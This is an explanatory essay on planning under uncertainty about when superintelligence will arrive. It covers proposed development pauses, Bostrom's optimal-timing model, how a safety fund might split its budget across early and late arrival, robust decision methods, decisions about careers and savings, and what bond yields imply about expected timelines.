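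In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI needs six more generations once it starts improving itself. With one wait per generation, 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by at most 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days by at most one to one and a half years. The actual delay could be shorter because researchers could keep working with the older models during each wait.

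A delay by one company may have less effect still, since the first developer to succeed sets the arrival date. Amodei writes that leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If a company with a three-month lead waited six months on its own, its nearest rival would get there first and the date would move by only three months, which is one reason to require the wait by law.

An American law has the same weakness in relation to China. Eli Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international agreement. So far the two governments have moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. After meeting President Xi in November, President Trump said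 they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

In a memo summarised by VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's leaders propose that companies adopt shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold, so the date would depend on how long the proofs took.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect on the first arrival |
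|---|---|---|
| Chip licences for data centres serving Chinese companies | In force | Small, unless a Chinese company would have been first |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and postponed training | Voluntary, one company | Later, by weeks or a few months |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Little direct effect |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for all leading US developers | Proposal | Later, by up to about a year and a half |
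| Shared limits on capability | Proposal | Later, by an unknown amount |
| International slowdown | Proposal | Later, by years |

A temporary halt may also delay later milestones by less time than the halt itself lasts. Toby Ord, who favours a moratorium on superintelligence, acknowledges that computing power could accumulate during one and that developers might race ahead when it ended.

The main charge against Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", in which leading firms shape their industry's rules to their own advantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argues that the requirements are fixed costs that a large company with a single family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates worry about small models too, because people can download them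 and remove their safeguards. Sacks's argument is stronger against audits than against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models. But his position makes the charge influential in Washington, so a planner should put lower odds on the law than they would based on the companies' public agreement alone.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Decisions about AI depend partly on the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues explain that an early date can attract money and talent, which speeds up development, while a late date can discourage investment and slow it down. Such a forecast is self-fulfilling when people's response to it makes it come true.

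Moore's law is the standard example. The semiconductor industry based its shared plans on the trend in chip improvement. Gordon Moore, who first observed the trend, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't match the trend. The forecast helped suppliers and manufacturers prepare for the same generation of chips at the same time.

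A company can do something similar with a dated goal. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Staff can use such goals to decide where to put their effort, and rivals can use them to judge how fast they may have to move.

The first of OpenAI's dates has passed, but whether the company met its goal depends on what counts as an intern. The survey of OpenAI's researchers suggests that the models are useful assistants, but it doesn't show that they can take on a research project as a human intern would. A company that sets a vague goal and judges the result itself can nearly always claim success, so the goal is better evidence of where OpenAI is putting its effort than of how much progress it has made.

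A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as warnings of year-2000 computer failures did by prompting repairs. If forecasts of early superintelligence led governments to halt development in 2027, superintelligence would not arrive on the predicted dates. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no slowdown, so a halt would leave it untested, though critics would probably still count it as a failure.

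### Are near dates hype?

Some critics think people announce early dates mainly because doing so benefits them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) defines "deep hype" as a long-running promise to transform civilisation at some undefined future time. Because nobody can check the promise yet, it can keep attracting investment for years. On this account, the promise of AGI also makes regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the natural guardians of the future.

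The communication scholar Dave Karpf makes a related criticism of Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable and objects to letting the industry police itself. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

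These criticisms don't show that a company's forecast is false, because a firm can profit from saying something true. Belsunces Gonçalves analyses the effects of AI leaders' promises and leaves open whether the technology will arrive. The argument also applies better to "AGI will one day transform civilisation" than to a dated, checkable claim such as Anthropic's for early 2027.

The critics also disagree about what the dates are for. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks the promise of AGI helps companies escape regulation, while Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation that suits it. If the same date can serve both purposes, a planner can tell little about whether it is right from its usefulness to a lobbyist. A planner learns more from the forecaster's record and from whether people with different interests reach similar dates.

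### Choosing when to build it

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), Nick Bostrom asks when people should want superintelligence to arrive. He compares building it to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, in which a player risks death for no good reason. The heart patient may die on the operating table but will die fairly soon without the operation. Waiting for a better surgeon makes the operation safer but increases the risk of dying before it happens.

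His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would drop to 33%.

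That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the risk fall each year as safety research advances. Someone with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year. Suppose the risk from AI is p and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers that risk by 0.1p, but adds a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. The two balance when 0.1p = 0.025(1 − p), or p = 20%. In the full model, they balance at about 19%. If the risk started at 50%, it would take 9.4 years to fall to that level.

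The table gives some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

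For a starting risk of 50% or 80%, the waits in the table are longest when safety improves slowly. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting gains nothing without any progress. Bostrom concludes that in many cases developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

These waits change a great deal if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year is 29 years instead of none. If the risk stays at 50%, the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching. Nobody has reliable figures for the starting risk or the speed of safety research. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, which would imply one of the longer waits, while Amodei believes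 the right choices can make the risk very small.

Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive today. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and his earlier work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile for someone who counts those generations too. He says a full answer would have to consider that view.

The surgery comparison is also weak because a heart patient accepts a risk to their own life, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. Ord argues that anyone who imposes an enormous risk on strangers should meet ordinary standards of evidence, and that superintelligence would be very hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. A 20-year-old and a 90-year-old might also reasonably choose different dates, and using an average of 40 remaining years obscures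 that conflict.

Finally, the patient in the comparison can choose the day of the operation, but no single person or institution can now choose the day for superintelligence. Several companies and at least two governments would have to wait together. Bostrom grants that there may be no single launch, though he expects the same trade-offs to apply to a gradual process.

### Who can take the date as given

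Most individuals can treat the date as outside their control. A nurse who retrains or saves more will not make superintelligence arrive sooner or later. But governments and companies may change the date, so the nurse should use an unconditional forecast, or lower a conditional one, as in the example where 50% became 35%.

A large government or a leading AI company cannot use the 35% in the same way. The figure is below 50% only because the forecaster thinks someone may slow development. If the US government read it, found the risk tolerable and decided to do nothing, it would remove one of the most likely sources of that slowdown, and the chance would rise back towards 50%. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how the timeline changes under different policies. A legislature considering Amodei's proposal would want at least two forecasts, one with the waiting period in law and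 one without it.

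## Choosing a plan when the date is uncertain

Even after allowing for slowdowns, a planner faces a wide range of possible dates and usually has only one budget. Money spent preparing for AI that arrives next year may not help if it arrives in 2045.

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Toby Ord describes two mistakes that policymakers often make. Some hear that experts disagree and feel free to believe whichever credible date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as if it won't, because experts consider that credible too. Others wait for the uncertainty to clear. Ord thinks it probably won't clear until the arrival is imminent, when only crude emergency measures will be possible.

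The mayor could do better by preparing for more than one case. An evacuation plan would help if the volcano erupted next year, and a bank of earth to divert the lava would help if it erupted in ten years.

### Comparing plans period by period

A planner can do without a single date by following four steps:

1. List the periods in which AI might arrive.
2. Give each period a probability.
3. Estimate what each plan would achieve if AI arrived in each period.
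4. Multiply each estimate by its probability and add up the results.

The total is the plan's expected value, which is what it would achieve on average if the same situation came up many times.

Ord split Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by US presidential term, which covers the first two steps. The table adds the third step for an invented fund that pays for work to make advanced AI safer. The fund's early work, such as emergency procedures for today's AI companies, helps only if advanced AI arrives during the current term, while its later work, such as founding a new research field, helps only if it arrives after that.

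| AI arrives | Probability | Does early work pay off? | Does later work pay off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | Yes | No |
| In the next term, to January 2033 | 35% | No | Yes |
| In the term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | No | Yes |
| Later | 24% | No | Yes |

Early work therefore has a 28% chance of paying off, and later work has a 72% chance.

### How much to spend on the less likely case

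Suppose that progress on each kind of work grows with the square root of the money spent on it, because the fund pays for the best projects first. A quarter of the budget then buys half as much progress as the whole budget would. Real returns could have a different shape.

Let p be the chance of early arrival and x the share of the budget that goes to early work. If spending the whole budget on the right case counts as 1, the expected progress is

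V = p√x + (1 − p)√(1 − x).

A fund that planned only for the likelier case would set x to zero and get 0.72. It could do better by moving money to early work for as long as the last dollar did more good there. It should stop when the last dollar does equal good in both places:

p / (2√x) = (1 − p) / (2√(1 − x)).

Solving this gives the best share:

x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

With p at 0.28, the best share is 13% and the expected progress is 0.77. That 13% produces 36% of the progress the whole budget could have made in the early case, while progress in the later case falls by only 7%.

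A mixture is best here because returns diminish. If every dollar bought the same amount of progress, the fund should spend everything on later work, since that has a 72% chance of being useful and early work has only a 28% chance. The best share for early work depends on how quickly returns diminish. If progress grew with the logarithm of spending, which flattens faster than the square root, that share would be 28%, the same as the probability. If progress grew with spending to the power of 0.8, which is close to constant returns, it would be under 1%. Two people who agree about the forecast can therefore disagree about how much to hedge if one of them expects the good projects to run out sooner.

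A fund might also mix its spending to avoid the risk of achieving nothing. *When portfolio theory can help environmental investment planning reduce climate risk* examined 26 conservation cases and found that mixed portfolios work best in certain conditions, such as when the investments do well in opposite scenarios. The fund's two kinds of work meet that condition. A cautious fund might therefore spread its money even if returns were constant, although it would achieve less on average.

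### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

So far a given amount of early work has done as much good in its case as later work does in its own. People who work on AI safety call the good that an effort would do in a given scenario its leverage. If early work has k times the leverage of later work, kp replaces p in the formula, but 1 − p stays the same:

x = (kp)² / ((kp)² + (1 − p)²).

The best share rises from 13% to 38% if early work counts double and to 58% if it counts triple, and it falls to 4% if early work counts half. The fund's decision therefore depends as much on leverage as on the forecast, though forecasters have spent far more effort on dates than on leverage.

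The main argument for giving extra weight to early arrival is that fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's work makes more difference. Cotton-Barratt (2015) made this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, taking "soon" to mean within twenty years and "later" to mean the fifty years after that. Because nobody knew how hard AI safety was, he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. An extra year of work then adds a tenth as much to that chance if the total is ten times as large.

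Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as work aimed at later arrival.

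A second model favoured later work. It assumes that work done today attracts more work, so a 1% boost now is still a 1% boost when AI arrives. The extra work that the later problem will receive therefore no longer lowers the value of working on it now, and the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already had. By the median estimate, the later problem had received three times as much. This made early work worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much as later work. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two models and leans weakly towards doing more early work. The estimates also varied widely. With the lowest estimate of the ratio of total work, 1.4 instead of 10, even the first model would favour later work.

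*Timelines to what?* makes a more recent case for giving earlier years extra weight. It starts from researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. It then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is clearer which companies and politicians matter. It divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three.

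| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The weights reverse the choice between starting work in 2027 and first taking a two-year degree that makes someone 40% more effective until 2036. Without them, starting at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With them, starting at once scores 87 and taking the degree scores 60. The threefold weight comes from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and *Timelines to what?* concedes that it may be totally wrong. But the unweighted scores are so close that any early weight above 1.2 would favor starting at once.

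Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argue against a general rule of this kind in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They point out that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be afterwards. They estimated how good it would be for three dates by which AI research might be fully automated, by multiplying the chances of avoiding other failures, such as a handful of people seizing power. Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Their estimates were lower for 2027 than for 2035 mainly because a fast takeoff makes it easier to concentrate power, and lower for 2045 mainly because authoritarian countries would have more influence.

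On these figures, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk of takeover by 29% more than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable, or by 54% more on MacAskill's. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve that larger reduction. Funders probably can't, because it takes time to train people and start organisations that can use large sums. If the invented fund's early and later work reduced the risk equally, its early share would fall from 13% to about 6% on MacAskill's figures. But both say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, and they trust the method more than the numbers.

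Most people in this debate think early arrival would be more dangerous, but that could justify focusing on either early or late dates, because effort changes the most where the outcome is in doubt. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* explains that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the risk probably comes from unusually early dates, so effort should go there. If catastrophe is very likely, the early cases may be lost whatever anyone does, and effort might achieve more in later cases that people could still save.

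### The case for long projects

Ord now thinks he was wrong to believe it was too late to write another book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. That chance reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth, so the book is still the better choice if, given enough time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quicker project. If the chance of being too late were one in two, the book would have to do more than twice as much good.

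Some long projects easily meet that standard because their results compound. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, a community of people who pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time once they account for AI's arrival. Long research might even continue past the arrival of an early AGI. David Manheim points out in a reply to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) that superintelligence could still be a long way off at that point.

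Long projects also have to be useful in a world that may differ from today's. By 2035, according to Forethought, other companies may lead in AI, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. A detailed plan for influencing today's officials would then be of little use, but trained people and basic research would probably still help. Ord therefore advises against compromising one's values to please whoever is in charge now.

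Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may be betting on it too heavily. Both could be true, because the best use of one fund's money depends on what others are spending. If other funders had already paid for most of the good early projects, the invented fund could reasonably spend nothing on them, and the combined spending could still be well balanced.

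### When nobody trusts the probabilities

The fund's early share depends heavily on whose forecast it uses. Ege Erdil's forecast of a 10–20% chance of arrival before 2029 implies a share of 1–6%, while Kokotajlo's November forecast of over 50% implies more than half.

In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call this kind of situation deep uncertainty, meaning that people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to results. Their method, robust decision making, starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts use computers to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find out what the failures have in common, and change the plan to prevent them.

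A water agency in southern California used the method to test its 25-year plan in 200 futures. The plan failed in about 120 of them, costing at least 20% more than expected. The high costs came from a combination of much less rain, less of that rain reaching underground reserves, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. If the agency kept the same first steps but checked supply and demand every five years and corrected any large gap, the plan failed in about 30 futures. Adding more recycling and storage at the start cut the failures to 25. Even customers who doubted climate change could support this plan, because they did not have to agree on a forecast.

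The invented fund can also work backwards to find how likely early arrival must be for its 13% share to beat spending nothing on early work. That threshold is about 16%. Kokotajlo's forecast is far above it, and Erdil's range spans it. The fund's directors may find it easier to agree on whether the chance is above 16% than on an exact number.

The directors could also decide what result would be good enough and look for a plan that achieves it in as many futures as possible. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this robust satisficing in *What Makes A Good Decision?*. If the fund wants at least half of the possible progress in either case, it can give early work any share from 25% to 75%. The 13% share would achieve only 36% in the early case. But the result depends on the standard the directors pick. No split would achieve 80% in both cases, since the most the fund can guarantee is 71%.

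Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise two deeper problems with this approach. First, calling a plan robust requires measuring how many futures it succeeds in, and that measure may implicitly be a probability. If the water agency had tested more dry futures, for example, its original plan would have failed more often. Second, it is unclear why anyone should settle for a good-enough plan when a better one is available. Mogensen and Thorstad think both problems may have answers. For the second, they compare the method to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Each possible future is treated as a voter that approves every plan that would do well enough in it.

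A planner can also choose by minimax regret, which means picking the plan whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. A plan's regret in a given future is how much less it achieves than the best plan for that future. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used this rule to compare climate policies across 100 models of the climate and economy.

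Under this rule, the invented fund would split its money equally, and its regret would be 0.29 in either case. If early work counted double, the fund would give it 64%. But the rule ignores probability, so the fund would still split its money equally if early arrival had a one-in-a-thousand chance. Even at 28%, an equal split gives expected progress of 0.71, slightly less than the fund would get by ignoring early arrival.

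The fund could avoid this by treating the forecasts as a range. Suppose its directors put the chance of early arrival between 10% and 60%, which covers Erdil's forecast and a figure somewhat above one half for Kokotajlo's. For any split, they can work out how far it falls short of the best split at each probability in that range. Giving early work about 25% keeps the largest shortfall as small as possible.

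| How the fund chooses | Early share | Progress if AI arrives early | Progress if AI arrives later | Expected progress at 28% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the likelier case | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Highest expected value | 13% | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Minimax regret, chance between 10% and 60% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Minimax regret, no probabilities | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If the 28% forecast is right, a 25% share reduces the fund's expected progress by only about 1%, and it protects the fund much better if the forecast is too low. In this example, 25% is therefore a better choice than 13% for anyone who doubts the forecast, unless they are confident that it is too high.

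### Keeping options open

The fund could instead hold its money back until it knows more. If a reliable warning came early enough, the fund could spend everything on the right case, and its expected progress would rise from 0.77 to 1. If the warning came too late for early work to achieve anything, expected progress would be 0.72, the same as if the fund had ignored early arrival from the start.

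Waiting therefore beats the best split if early work started after the warning would still achieve at least 19% of what it could achieve by starting now. This low threshold depends on the warning never being wrong and on later work losing nothing by the delay. If the delay made later work 10% less effective, the threshold would rise to 44%. A new research field could easily lose more than 10%, because it takes years to grow.

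Planners often lose less by starting with the work that is easiest to leave, which keeps their options open. Delaney points out that people who prepare for early arrival can change course if AI takes longer, whereas people who prepare for late arrival may have no time left to change. Work such as building a community is an exception, because nobody can rush it at the end. A fund might therefore spend a little on such work now and keep more of its other spending flexible.

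### When a single working date is reasonable

A group may still need to agree on one date. If one team expects superintelligence in 2028 and another in 2035, they may build parts that don't fit together or finish them years apart. The chip industry solved this kind of problem with shared plans based on Moore's law.

The best date for this purpose need not be the median. Suppose that each year of being ready too late costs L, and each year of being ready too early costs E. Finishing a year later saves E if AI has not yet arrived and costs L if it has. If F is the chance that AI has arrived by the chosen date, the two balance when

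E(1 − F) = L·F, or F = E / (E + L).

A group should plan for the median date only if being a year too late does as much harm as being a year too early. If being late is nine times as harmful, the group should plan for the 10th percentile, which was 2027 in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast. Delaney suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile, which would have been early 2029 in the same forecast. In this simple model, that is the right choice if being a year too late does about 2.3 times as much harm as being a year too early.

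People often argue that preparing too late is far worse than preparing too early, because governments could face dangerous AI without safeguards, while early preparation wastes only some money. Sarma and colleagues reply that preparing too early also does harm, which is easier to overlook. Premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. The argument against being late could also, if taken far enough, justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. A group that picks an early working date should therefore be able to say roughly how much worse it would be to prepare a year late than a year early.

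Planners should also keep the working date separate from their forecast. After a year of planning around 2029, a team may start to treat 2029 as its forecast and cancel worthwhile projects that would be ready in 2030. To prevent this, planners can write the full range of dates next to the working date, or give different teams different dates. Delaney thinks people at leading AI companies should focus more on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agree about the forecast.

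Planning around a single date also does little harm when the plan has a short lead time, because a company that can prepare in three months can pick another date afterwards.

The choice of date hardly matters if every credible date leads to the same action. Sarma and colleagues say that the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice to decision-makers. That is true for a government that needs eight years to train inspectors, since it has to start now for any date up to 2034. But the difference does matter to a security team whose new defences take two years to build, because they would be ready in time for 2030 but not for 2027. A planner can check by replacing the working date with the 10th and 90th percentile dates. If the next step stays the same, the planner can take it without settling the date.

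## Planning a career, an education and savings

A fund can spend 13% of its budget on early arrival, but individuals can't divide a decision such as whether to do a doctorate in the same way. Most people make only a few large decisions about study, work and money, and some are hard to undo. Individuals can't change the date, so they should use forecasts that already allow for slowdowns.

### A book and a doctorate

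A one-in-five chance that Ord's next book will come too late reduces its expected value by a fifth. Before writing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival, he also worried that AGI might be too close, as he recalls in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The book came out in time, and people who work on those threats now tell him that it inspired them. One success doesn't prove that the worry was unreasonable, but Ord would have missed that success if he had treated an early date as certain.

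The result is much worse for a longer project and a nearer forecast. Suppose a student starts a six-year doctorate in January 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gives a 63% chance that AI as good as top experts will exist by January 2033, when the student would finish. If the doctorate is worthless once such AI exists, its expected value falls to 37% of what it would otherwise be.

Whether a doctorate is worth starting despite the risk of finishing too late depends on the alternative. A doctorate finished in time might be worth m times as much as the second-best option. If the second-best option provides its value immediately, it is the better choice when the chance of finishing the doctorate too late is above 1 − 1/m.

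| Value of the doctorate compared with the second-best option | Second-best option wins if the chance of being too late is above |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 33% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 67% |
| 5 times | 80% |

At a probability of 63%, the doctorate has to be worth 2.7 times as much as the alternative. Ord thinks it is fairly common for a person's best option to be several times better than the next, so some doctorates would meet that threshold.

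The comparison also undervalues the doctorate, because few alternatives pay off immediately. If a research job took two years to produce anything useful, it would have a 28% chance of being too late under the same forecast, and the doctorate would have to be worth only 1.95 times as much as the job. If a quarter of the doctorate's value came from papers finished within those two years, the figure would fall to about 1.6. A student who expects early arrival therefore has good reason to prefer a programme that lets students publish early.

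People who want to work on AI safety or governance also have to consider that direct work may be worth more now, while few others are doing it. Ord thinks that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

### Work, and whether to leave university

A student who mainly wants to earn a living needs a different date, the one when employers can buy the same work from AI for less. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. His own forecast for 2027 is 12%. Assisting workers is far from replacing them, but even with an average this low, AI may already do much of the work in some occupations.

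Students may already be acting on their expectations. In October 2026 the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from US colleges, reported that enrolment in computing programmes had fallen.

Worry about finding a first coding job could put students off computing even if they had never heard of an AI forecast, so the fall doesn't show that they expect superintelligence. It also doesn't show whether avoiding computing is wise. Students who started in autumn 2026 will mostly graduate in 2030, and if employers still need programmers then, a smaller class will face less competition.

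Leaving university early is riskier than changing subject. Suppose a student with two years left could start a job now instead, that finishing the degree would raise their pay by a quarter, and that AI ends all paid work when it arrives. The table again uses Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, with one typical date for each period, and leaves out tuition fees.

| AI ends paid work around | Chance | Gain from finishing the degree, in years of a non-graduate's pay |
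|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 28% | −1 |
| January 2031 | 35% | −1.5 |
| January 2035 | 13% | −0.5 |
| January 2052 | 24% | +3.75 |

Leaving makes the student better off in three of the four periods, which together have a 76% chance. Yet the average gain from finishing is almost zero, because finishing gains much more in the late case than it loses in the others. If the degree raised pay by half instead of a quarter, finishing would be better by an average of 1.8 years' pay. Including tuition fees would favour leaving. A delay between the arrival of AI and the end of paid work would favour finishing, and electricity's slow spread through factories suggests such a delay is possible.

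Many universities let students take a leave of absence, so a student with an unusually good job offer can try the job for a year without giving up their place.

### Is it pointless to save for retirement?

Some people argue that saving for retirement makes no sense if superintelligence is near, because it would either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that they wouldn't need the savings.

The writer L Rudolf L argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that the idea that money won't matter is "most likely completely incorrect". Today a company that wants mental work done has to pay people. With AGI it could buy data centres and software instead, so people who live on wages would lose bargaining power while owners of capital would keep theirs. Trammell and Patel similarly conclude that full automation would probably make inequality grow indefinitely and favour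 the most patient investors. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) raises the more immediate concern that if AGI took many people's jobs, those with little saved might be unable to support themselves.

L Rudolf L's main point in the essay was that societies would have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer needed. He did not mean the essay as financial advice, and in the discussion of it he says he isn't really interested in whether individuals should save for AGI.

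Another person in that discussion argues that money would buy more happiness now than after AGI. Saving half an income today may mean living in a cheap flat instead of a nice house, but owning a whole planet after AGI would make life little better than owning half of one. Someone else replies that money might buy a longer life or a better mind after AGI, which people would value far more than a second half-planet.

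Savers also have to keep what they own. *Keeping capital is the challenge* argues that capital will hold its value only if investors can still get reliable information. Cash, shares and a power station could fare very differently, and all three depend on governments continuing to enforce property rights.

A saver can weigh these possibilities without deciding which is right. If spending a dollar today has a value of 1, saving a first dollar has a much higher value for someone with no savings, because it would help pay the rent after a job loss. For someone who already saves a sensible amount for an ordinary future, saving another dollar has a value of about 1. The probabilities and values in the table are invented.

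| Future | Chance | Value of the first dollars saved | Value of the last dollars saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings are useless | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Savings work as usual | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Savings are unusually valuable | 15% | 9 | 3 |
| Average | | 2.7 | 0.9 |

This person should save slightly less than before. Saving the last dollars breaks even when the chance that savings are useless equals the chance that they are unusually valuable times their extra value, which here is 15% × (3 − 1) = 30%. The case for saving the first dollars is much stronger. Even someone who gave the third future no chance should keep saving them unless savings had more than a two-thirds chance of being useless.

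A saver should estimate the chances of different outcomes in the years when they will need the money. A translator who lost all work in 2028 might have to live on savings for years before AI made anything abundant or a government created new benefits. During those years, the translator could draw on an ordinary account but not on a pension locked until 2050.

### What interest rates say about the date

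In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

Economists summarise the effect of growth in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

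r = ρ + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, including their yearly risk of death, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin takes growth of roughly 30% a year as the benchmark for transformative AI, which would give a rate of about 31%.

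Investors who are unsure would ask for less. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) models both extinction and limitless abundance as a date after which investments no longer matter. If lenders see a 20% chance that this date will come within ten years, they need 1.25 times the usual repayment to make a ten-year loan worthwhile, which adds about 2.3 percentage points to the yearly interest rate. A 50% chance adds about 7 points.

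Rates have risen since the argument appeared. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from 1.42% in January 2023 to 2.73% in May 2026 (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*). By mid-July it was 3.05%, which *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields Boring But Valuable* (Real Investment Advice, 2026) describes as the highest since the Treasury reintroduced these bonds in 2010. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.18% in June to 2.78% in October (FRED) and to 2.95% by early December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

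If lenders would otherwise have accepted a real return of zero, a ten-year yield of 2.95% would match a 25% chance that money stops mattering within ten years. In this simple model, the yield is too low to fit the view that superintelligence will probably make money irrelevant by 2030. It isn't clearly inconsistent with the expert panel's estimate of about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The 25% is a rough guide, not a strict ceiling, because real yields have sometimes been below zero.

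The recent rise in bond yields may also have little to do with superintelligence. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links it to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. A company that borrows to build data centres pushes rates up whether or not its lenders expect AI to transform the world.

Studies have found that interest rates fell around AI news, the opposite of what the argument might suggest. Andrews and Farboodi found that US government bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when major developers released new models. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the long-run real rate, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Their four estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in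 the three-day periods around AI news. They call the overall rise a puzzle. Their data end in 2025, so they do not cover the climb since June.

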